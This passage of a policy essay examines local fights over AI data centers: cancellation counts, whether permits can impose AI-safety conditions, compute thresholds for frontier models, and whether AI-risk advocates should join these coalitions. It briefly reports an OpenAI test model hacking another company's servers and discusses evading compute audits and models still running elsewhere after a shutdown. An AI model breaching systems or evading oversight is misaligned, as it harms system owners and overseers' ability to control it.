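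A city could keep some leverage after construction starts by approving a campus in phases. If each new phase needs its own conditional permit, as AI Now recommends for expansions, the developer will already have spent billions of dollars on the first buildings when it applies for more land and power. It can't easily build the second phase elsewhere if it wants all the chips close together. This is probably the closest a city can come to the position of a licensing board ruling on a finished reactor.

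### How many projects stop, and where do they go?

Data center cancellations after local opposition rose from two in 2023 to six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to data from the research service Heatmap Pro reported in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counted at least $260 billion of cancelled investment in the first nine months of 2026, half of it in the third quarter. Developers eventually cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026, up from 40 percent in 2025.

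The trackers count different things, so their totals don't match.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled after local opposition | 25 | More than $50 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled after local opposition | — | At least $260 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
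| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped by community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

The AI security company 10a Labs maintains Data Center Watch, a research project. Its figures come from Fortune (2026) for 2025, from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) for the second quarter. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted less than half as much cancelled investment as Heatmap for the same three months. Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned spending.

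Relae's count of 16 cancelled projects is the most useful for judging leverage because it includes how each one ended. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the number was up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) breaks the 16 down into seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals by developers. In eleven cases, then, the local government ended the project by refusing it rather than bargaining, which left no permit to attach conditions to. Some of these governments may have rejected terms that the developer offered, but the projects still ended without a data center.

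Governments are also acting earlier. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes states and localities from Alaska to Florida that restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one. Early restrictions spare residents a fight over a specific project, but a developer who has spent nothing in a county can go elsewhere without losing money.

Fighting sometimes works quickly for developers. Fortune reported that Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a $16 billion data center, the developer sued over the zoning decision, and the township settled in return for money for local services. Construction began weeks after the rejection. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that more developers are now fighting back and winning. For a company with a strong case, T may be only a month or two, which makes fighting cheap even when each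 month is expensive.

It is harder to learn how many cancelled projects reappear elsewhere, because the trackers count the proposals that end and developers don't have to announce that a new proposal replaces an old one. The two best-known cases of relocation both need qualifying.

xAI responded to the dispute over its Memphis turbines by building a power plant about a kilometer away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe this as a decision to avoid permitting. The plant grew from 27 turbines in February 2026 to 69 in July, with a capacity of more than 1.2 gigawatts. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites it as an example of a project that moved after local pushback and still affected people who breathe the same air. But xAI kept its computing halls in Memphis and moved only the part that needed the difficult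 permit, which was much cheaper than moving everything.

Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that a developer withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, and then turned to a similar project about a hundred miles away in Stokes County. A reader objected in the comments that the Matthews site covered 120 acres, while the Stokes County site covered 1,800 acres beside a coal plant. If so, the second project may be a separate and much larger venture. Either way, withdrawing from Matthews did not stop the company from pursuing a project elsewhere in the state.

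Other withdrawals have no such record. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a developer who dropped a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after changes to the zoning rules and local protests. Meta's reported project in Howell Township, Michigan, was also withdrawn after the township paused approvals for six months. Some of this demand plausibly went to other sites, but nobody has shown how much.

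Companies can also build abroad. Understanding AI notes that OpenAI announced a gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates in July 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models how companies choose countries, with factors including construction costs, operating costs, taxes and the time a site takes to open. Since chips make up about two-thirds of the capital cost and cost roughly the same everywhere, an earlier opening date abroad could easily outweigh cheaper land at home. Export controls on chips and worries about the security of model weights discourage building abroad.

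So far, opponents haven't stopped the largest sites from growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Shortages of power and equipment also delay projects, and the trackers may credit opponents with some cancellations that would have happened anyway. SemiAnalysis acknowledges delays and cancellations but disputes that every project is late. Its examples include a site for the cloud company Oracle, which it now expects to open only in 2029 because of a permitting impasse.

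### From the site to the model

Nuclear licensing worked partly because the company that held the licence also owned and ran the reactor. At a data center, a construction firm may own the campus, a cloud company may lease it, and an AI developer may rent the chips by the hour. The permit binds whoever holds it, and that company may not control how the AI developer trains or releases its models.

The city may not know who the developer is when it votes, because many localities have signed nondisclosure agreements and a landlord may not have found a tenant yet. Tenants can also leave. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents computing power to Anthropic and Google on contracts that allow cancellation with 90 days' notice, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. If a city required outside evaluation of every model trained at such a site, a tenant could leave before the first evaluation was due.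 A landlord could write the condition into its lease, but tenants would then face terms that other landlords don't impose.

Developers can also split training across several data centers, as Google did in 2023 with its first Gemini Ultra model. If one of four sites in four states has a strict permit, a developer can shift the work to the other three. When training ends, it can send the weights to any other data center over a network. A condition on the training site would then not apply to the copies that customers use.

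A developer who refused every permit condition could probably still find existing chips, but using them would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies that rent it out. Those companies also use it themselves, though, and Epoch AI found that demand for running models seems to be growing much faster than supply.

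### How much computing power a frontier model needs

The case for site permits as a safety tool assumes that dangerous models need very large sites. In December 2026 Anthropic released figures that weaken this assumption. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some of the evidence appears in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet scored almost the same on a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. The last of them still did markedly better on Anthropic's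 index of capabilities, because of improvements in later training.

A developer would need about 14,000 of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, by a rough calculation that assumes the chips run at a third of their peak speed. Each rack holds 72 chips and draws about 130 kilowatts, so the job would take about 200 racks and 25 megawatts, a twentieth of the 500-megawatt campus's capacity. The whole campus could do the same job in about five days.

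A 25-megawatt site would fall outside New York's pause, which starts at 50 megawatts, and only just within the Sanders bill, which starts at 20. This gap in coverage will probably widen as algorithms become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that they become roughly six times more efficient each year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model a year later on about 4 megawatts.

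Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the starting point in California's SB 53, can miss capable ones, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower for large developers, though McCandlish expects that to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A city permit that used the 10^26 threshold would not cover most of the Claude models of 2026.

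*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the figures undermine proposed international agreements to monitor large clusters of chips. A reply pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest ones, which an AI safety condition would mainly target, may well have used more.

There is also a good case that computing power still limits progress. Developers need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run, and most better algorithms come out of those experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms but counts computing power for experiments among the inputs to that share. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which has grown exponentially alongside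 computing power since 2019. In its model, spending on computing power also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in computing power would slow the growth in capabilities proportionally. The model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more chips.

Spending supports the same conclusion. Heatmap expects the largest technology companies to invest more than $800 billion in data centers and AI in 2026, and developers are paying rents several times what the computing power costs to supply. Much of that capacity serves customers, so the spending doesn't prove that training needs it. But customers' payments also fund research, and Kaplan still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

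These two views can be reconciled. A freeze on most of the country's new sites would probably slow AI progress, since developers would have fewer chips for experiments and customers. But a condition on a single campus would do little, because the developer could train the same model on a small fraction of its other capacity. Five hundred megawatts is a twentieth of what Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX alone to build by the end of 2027.

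### Who would check?

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at operating reactors since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. They have offices at the plant, may go almost anywhere in it without notice, read the operators' logs, and can call in specialists from a regional office. The NRC can fine the owner or order the reactor to shut down.

A city building department inspects a data center at set stages of construction and checks the wiring, exits and sprinklers against written codes. After the certificate of occupancy, its staff may not return for years unless someone complains. An inspector in the server hall could not tell from the racks and cables whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

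| Sample condition | Who could check it | What they would need | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and model-weight security | Police for the site; specialist testers for the networks | Permission to try to break in | Copies of the weights at other sites |
| Disclosure of developer and computing capacity | City staff, with an outside engineer | Leases, power bills and a count of the racks | A change of tenant after the permit |
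| Outside evaluation before release | An independent evaluator | Access to the unreleased model and to the staff who built it | Models that the developer trained elsewhere |
| Incident reporting | A state AI office or an auditor | Internal logs and protected whistleblowers | Incidents that nobody records |
| Tested shutdown on order | Fire service and utility for the power; AI specialists for the model | A live drill | Copies that keep running elsewhere |

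Disclosure of computing capacity is the easiest condition to enforce, because outsiders can already estimate it. Epoch AI tracks the largest American AI sites with satellite images and developers' permit filings, and has used the filings to forecast when new phases will open. A city that had an engineer compare the declared number of chips with the site's power use would catch any large lie. Checking what the chips are used for is far harder. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job it runs, with its chip-hours and purpose, and have auditors check the log. They concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, and estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. That system covers all of a company's computing, but a single county would see only its own site's share.

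A physical shutdown is easy to test. A fire chief can watch the operator switch off a server hall, and a utility can cut the supply. Cutting power to a site with its own gas turbines, like the one in Southaven, would require the operator's cooperation or a valve on the gas line. The more useful drill would have the company withdraw a misbehaving model everywhere it runs, but that would extend beyond any one building, and local officials could not confirm that the company had found every copy.

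Model evaluation demands the most expertise. METR, an independent group that tests advanced AI, had unusually broad access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the group could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did not want confidential information to help competitors. A zoning board that required such an evaluation would receive a conclusion it could not check. Board members could reasonably rely on METR's reputation, as they rely on a traffic engineer's, but a reactor licensing board could make the experts explain their evidence under oath.

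The closest equivalent to a resident inspector would work inside the company, not at a site. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. If the plan works, a permit could require the developer to maintain this kind of arrangement, and the city would need only an annual letter from the evaluators. But Anthropic would be admitting them voluntarily, and a developer that most needed watching might refuse.

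Violations would also be hard to punish in proportion. The NRC could fine Zimmer's owner before stopping the work. A city's strongest penalty is to revoke the permit, and few councils would close a $22 billion campus, with its jobs and tax payments, because a tenant reported an incident three days late. A development agreement could set smaller penalties, such as a fixed payment for each late report or the loss of part of a tax abatement. A city would be more likely to enforce those, though a company earning billions of dollars a year from the site might pay them rather than comply.

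## Should people worried about AI risk join the fights over data centers?

Joining makes sense for people worried about AI risk if they can add a demand about AI models to the coalition's list before bargaining starts. Otherwise their partners could win everything they ask for while developers go on training models as before. Opponents of data centers mostly object to the water, power, noise and bills, and the measures voters passed in November 2026 restrict buildings. Writers who disagree about joining often have different fights in mind. A federal freeze could slow AI development itself, but a developer refused by one county can try another.

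### Buying time for Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders supports local moratoria but has further reasons for a national one. Sanders (2026), in *We Need a Federal Moratorium on Data Center Construction*, agreed that data centers strain land, water and electricity supplies, and added that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and might escape human control. When he introduced a moratorium bill a month later, he said it would slow the technology and give Congress time to debate rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some environmentalists accept this approach. Food & Water Watch, which had organized a letter from more than 230 groups calling for a national moratorium, advised his office on the bill, and its policy director said it made sense for the bill to focus mainly on the dangers of AI (Mother Jones, 2026).

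Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, doubt that anyone would make good use of the time gained by pausing data center construction. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, they cite the 2023 open letter in which more than 31,000 people asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The companies kept going, no catastrophe followed, and, according to Koopman and Frazier, none of the signatories proposed a workable set of rules in the next three years. The two also argue that freezing construction "rations progress through politics" because it gives whoever controls the permits control over computing power.

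The point about rationing is a good one against local permits, because a county that refuses a site over noise treats a frontier developer the same as a company that runs billing software. Later events have weakened the rest of the argument. California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, and by September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a federal power to block unsafe models. Koopman and Frazier also described AI's troubles so far as human failures, not systems escaping human control, but that summer an OpenAI test model hacked another company's servers, as The New Republic recounts. Still, legislators wrote the state laws without a pause, which weakens Sanders's case that they need one.

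In *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay in Asterisk, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge shares Sanders's worry and asks what Congress would do with the extra time. Purser wants it to tighten chip export controls, protect whistleblowers and fund a federal institute that could require evaluations of frontier models. Congress could do all of that without restricting data center construction. Supporters of the moratorium can answer that Congress could have done so already and hasn't, and that a freeze would at least make further delay expensive for the industry.

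### Can local fights reach the AI industry?

In *The data center bankshot*, David Karpf, who studies politics and digital media, makes a case for local fights that doesn't depend on Congress. He was answering a column by David Wallace-Wells, who doubted that blocking sites would do anything about a few tech executives designing everyone else's future. Karpf concedes that energy use wouldn't be among his top ten worries about AI, but he thinks fights over energy can still lead to the larger questions.

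The argument is that local refusals slow construction. AI companies depend on investors who believe the world will soon be transformed, and delays would weaken that belief. Investors would then pull out, the bubble would burst, and company heads would lose much of their political power, leaving the public with more say over how companies build and use AI. Karpf compares this to people using copyright law to get fake sexual images taken down because harassment complaints go nowhere.

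The case for joining these fights looks weak in several places. Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental effects and worries about advanced AI, cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year data center ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that none of the blocked sites would be built elsewhere, so the real delay would be even shorter. Masley adds that companies train frontier models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local refusal that has stopped one. Restrictions would mostly affect the sites that serve customers, so the public would get slower and more expensive AI while training continued.

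A bigger problem for anyone who fears advanced AI is that Karpf's plan works best if investors have overvalued the technology. Someone who expects AI to become dangerously capable should also expect customers to keep paying for it, and by late 2026 developers were renting chips for several times the cost of supplying them. A stock market crash might still slow the industry for a year or two, but it would be odd for someone who expects powerful AI to count on one.

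Karpf's best reply is that voters have few other options. He thinks the White House won't listen and Congress seldom passes laws, but a county board might do what residents ask. The New Republic similarly argues that most Americans can influence a data center but not a model's safeguards. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, so the federal route looks more open than it did when Karpf wrote in May.

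Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders support the local fights but think AI companies may welcome the focus on buildings. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they argue that companies can tolerate losing a good share of their proposals. Opponents do best against speculative, early-stage projects, while well-funded ones survive, as the OpenAI and Oracle site in Saline Township did after the developers sued. Schneier and Sanders would use the fights as a starting point for state regulation, a tax on AI computing and publicly controlled AI. They would be awkward allies for people worried about superintelligence, though, because they call the AI companies' dispute over safety mostly marketing and want organizers to steer debate toward corporate power.

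### Which pause would pass?

In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and ideas that begin on the outer wings of both parties rarely get them. In Leicht's view, a pause could pass only with help from people worried about jobs, household bills, the environment and concentrated wealth, all of whom have larger constituencies than AI safety does. Negotiators would likely trade away the safety terms first, so advocates might get a construction freeze without an export ban, or limits on releasing models without limits on what companies develop internally.

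A partial pause could be worse than none. If only the United States stopped building data centers, money, chips and engineers would eventually move to countries where American voters have no influence. Bernie Sanders's office notes that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both spoken in favor of slowing down, but each said it depended on other countries doing the same. Leicht thinks only a treaty could meet that condition, and that legislators who want a win before the next primaries would put it off.

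Purser makes the same objection, using Singapore as an example. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This is a fair guide to what happens when one county or small state refuses data centers, but a weaker guide to a national freeze in the United States, which hosts far more of the world's AI chips than Singapore ever did and can restrict where new ones go. Purser accepts that the United States has this power over chips but thinks it is slowly eroding, and would not use it to get other countries to adopt American labor and environmental priorities.

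Advocates often reply that even a failed bill can make milder proposals look reasonable. Leicht answers that this requires moderates who share the goal, and that Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the whole idea within hours. A reader of Purser's essay commented that people who came out of concern for water or jobs may listen to a warning about AI from someone who takes their worries seriously.

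Support for a pause has grown since then. Senator Josh Hawley called for a national moratorium in November. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that has the Ocasio-Cortez bill, has also called for one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Pallone is in line to chair that committee in January. Leicht therefore seems to have underestimated how far that support would spread. But Hawley's data center bill is about electricity costs, which fits Leicht's prediction about the kind of pause that would pass.

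Masley also worries that a moratorium could satisfy the public's demand for action. Voters might see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI companies than one who wants to regulate their models. Once a legislature has passed a ban, a bill on frontier models may seem unnecessary. Masley isn't confident about this, and Congress may end up passing both kinds of law or neither. He says a national moratorium with strict export controls could be good policy, but that unless the backlash against data centers leads to one, it brings the drawbacks with almost none of the benefits.

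Some critics of moratoria want better oversight instead, but they don't always mean oversight of AI models. Brookings recommends public data on each project, community benefit agreements, and protection for electricity customers. A town that followed this advice would learn a lot about a site's water use but nothing about what a company trains there. In the left-wing magazine Jacobin, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" that would probably concentrate wealth further. Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead supports the moratorium bill, arguing that only federal legislation could restrain an industry this large.

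### Should an ally repeat the water claims?

Masley's strongest objection is about honesty. He thinks many popular claims about data centers and water are false or misleading. For example, one story was about the effects of building a data center, but its widely read headline linked the center to dry taps nearby, and readers assumed that cooling the servers had used up the water.

AI safety advocates already ask people to believe the strange claim that software may soon endanger civilization. If they repeat a statistic about water that they know is wrong, a listener who checks it has a reason to dismiss the rest of what they say. Masley also expects bad arguments to attract people who don't want to examine arguments. And someone who believes that AI is a useless waste of water is unlikely to worry that it will become too powerful. As far as Masley knows, no AI safety group is spreading such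 claims.

People worried about AI risk can join these fights and support only the complaints that hold up. Some complaints do, since xAI ran turbines in a heavily polluted part of Memphis, and large new loads can raise electricity bills across a region. Masley thinks most communities would accept data centers if they knew all the harms and benefits, which is much harder to show. Advocates can ask a county for honest figures without settling that question.

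### What opponents say, and what voters passed

In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. The next month, Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned heavy use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, about a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and about a fifth mentioned bills or other costs. Most of the few remaining reasons were worries about AI itself.

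Records of actual disputes look similar. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reports that Heatmap Pro's review found concern about water in more than 40 percent of contested projects, ahead of energy use, electricity prices and noise. Spotlight PA (2026) counts more than 800 groups opposing some 1,500 planned data centers, and describes the opposition as a series of separate fights, each with its own concerns.

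The evidence favors believing the reasons opponents give, though people may name local effects because a pollster asked about a local building. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI, jobs and daily life. A poll of 6,800 Americans offers some support, since only 8 percent of opponents said they lived near a data center, according to Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* (2026). But people who live far from any data center can still blame one for a higher power bill, and more than half of the respondents in Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* held data centers largely responsible for rising electricity prices. In a separate post, Masley points out that Americans are mostly positive about the companies that build the largest sites, which would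 be surprising if they opposed the buildings to hurt the companies.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry won one. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that about 77 percent of voters opposed data center development and that citizens had started more than half of the measures. The results below come from Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

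| Where | What voters decided |
|---|---|
| Ohio, 21 measures | Included outright bans in five communities and bans above 25 megawatts in four others |
| Illinois, 7 measures | Backed moratoria or restrictions, or voted down advisory questions in favor of data centers |
| One community each in California and Florida | Banned data centers |
| One community in Nevada | Refused to allow them in a particular valley |
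| One community in New Jersey | Opposed an advisory question in their favor |
| One community in Wisconsin | Required voter approval for any development above $450 million |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected extra review of industrial projects, the industry's one win |

Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tracked ballot measures that included bans, size caps, votes on particular sites, agreements with developers and advisory questions. None of these types sets terms for AI models. The caps in four Ohio towns would also allow a 25-megawatt site, big enough to train a very capable model in about 100 days.

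### Three uses of the nuclear precedent

In a March Gallup survey, 71 percent of respondents opposed a data center in their area. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. Opponents of data centers like this comparison, and The New Republic cites it as a warning sign for the AI industry. But Gallup's nuclear data begin 22 years after the Three Mile Island accident, so they don't cover the fights over the Shoreham and Seabrook plants, when opposition may well have been higher. Majority opposition also doesn't stop nuclear plants from running. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant in their area, at a time when companies were spending billions to restart closed reactors.

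Opponents of a moratorium draw the opposite lesson. In *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Alex Pfeiffer, a former Trump White House official, compares today's campaigners with the Clamshell Alliance, which protested against the Seabrook nuclear plant. He writes that the alliance failed to stop Seabrook but that the anti-nuclear movement "won the war". Utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974, placed their last order in 1978, and cancelled 67 planned reactors in the decade after Three Mile Island. He says the country let frightened opponents stop construction for a while and then found it had forgotten how to build.

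Pfeiffer's own dates don't fit this story. The orders dried up before the 1979 accident, in years when electricity use was growing much more slowly than utilities had forecast and lenders were hard to find. Ehrlich's study of plants under construction in 1977 attributed more delay to weak demand than to all government action combined. The temporary licensing pause connected with Calvert Cliffs didn't end the industry either. It finished in May 1972, and utilities placed those 40-odd orders two years later. The Clamshell Alliance is also a poor example of effective opposition, because its protests delayed Seabrook far less than Massachusetts's refusal to plan an evacuation did.

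Pfeiffer's argument holds up better on the loss of suppliers and skilled workers. They did leave the nuclear industry, and that probably helped make Georgia's Vogtle reactors late and expensive. A short freeze would do less damage to data center construction, because builders finish a site in a year or two and can use much of the same labor on warehouses and factories. Pfeiffer also calls the "existential fear" behind the moratorium unfounded, but supports this with a Utah project's water rights and gas supply, which have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

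Purser compares AI with nuclear weapons instead of power plants. She argues that nonproliferation has worked fairly well because a bomb requires rare materials that governments can track, while a data center needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips. This is a good argument against treating buildings as the bottleneck, but a weaker one against controlling chips, which Purser concedes governments can restrict. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, suggests another precedent, the Minnesota farmers who fought high-voltage power lines across their land in the 1970s. Like most people opposing data centers today, those farmers were worried about what a project would do to the place where they lived, whereas the Clamshell Alliance called for an end to all nuclear construction.

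### If a developer met the demands

Suppose a developer offered a county closed-loop cooling that uses little water, its own power supply, quiet fans and money for schools, but promised nothing about AI models. Parts of this offer already exist. Nvidia has announced a cooling system that it says sharply reduces a site's water and energy needs, Axios reports. In March, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google signed a nonbinding agreement at the White House to pay the full cost of their energy, although experts told WIRED that it was largely symbolic.

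Such an offer could split the coalition. If everyone who cited resource use to Gallup changed sides, opposition would fall from 71 percent to about 36 percent. This estimate is crude because people have more than one reason for their opposition and some would refuse the offer anyway. But money clearly matters to many voters. In a Politico poll that Uptime Institute (2026) cites, support for a local data center halved if it added $10 to monthly energy bills. Heatmap's polling also found that opposition rose from just over 4 in 10 to more than 7 in 10 in well under a year, and it could presumably fall again.

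Opponents of the Palisades nuclear plant dropped their case in March 1971 in return for cooling towers and cleaner discharges, two months before the press reported that tests of emergency core cooling had failed. Saline Township settled its data center dispute for money. Georgia's proposed data center moratorium would exempt any project that neither raises bills nor causes pollution.

Many residents no longer believe what developers promise. *No data centers in my backyard*, by a reporter who toured towns with data center fights, describes this disbelief about cooling, taxes and jobs. The developers of Pfeiffer's Utah project say it will make all its own power and use less water than the farming it replaces, but more than 3,700 people still filed protests with the state. The president of the state senate lost a primary in June, apparently over the same project. Distrust may therefore hold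 a coalition together for some time after a developer has made a reasonable offer. But distrust leads to the project being refused, which leaves nobody to sign an AI safety term. A developer can also overcome distrust with water meters and a contract that the county can enforce.

People worried about AI risk would do best to ask for things their local partners already want. Residents want to know which company is coming and how much power it will use, and an AI regulator needs the same facts. Neighbors would also readily support a requirement to report security breaches. A demand for outside evaluation of models would be much harder to keep, because most residents would have to turn down roads and a school to get it. An advocate could persuade a friendly commissioner to put a ban on untested models in a county ordinance. Courts would probably strike it down, but the dispute might lead some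 voters to ask what an untested model is.

The same coalition has had more success stopping federal bills. Leicht acknowledges that these groups held together against proposals to override state AI laws because they only had to agree on what they opposed. Critics said the proposal the Senate dropped in 2025 would also have blocked local limits on data centers, so residents with no interest in AI models had their own reason to fight it.
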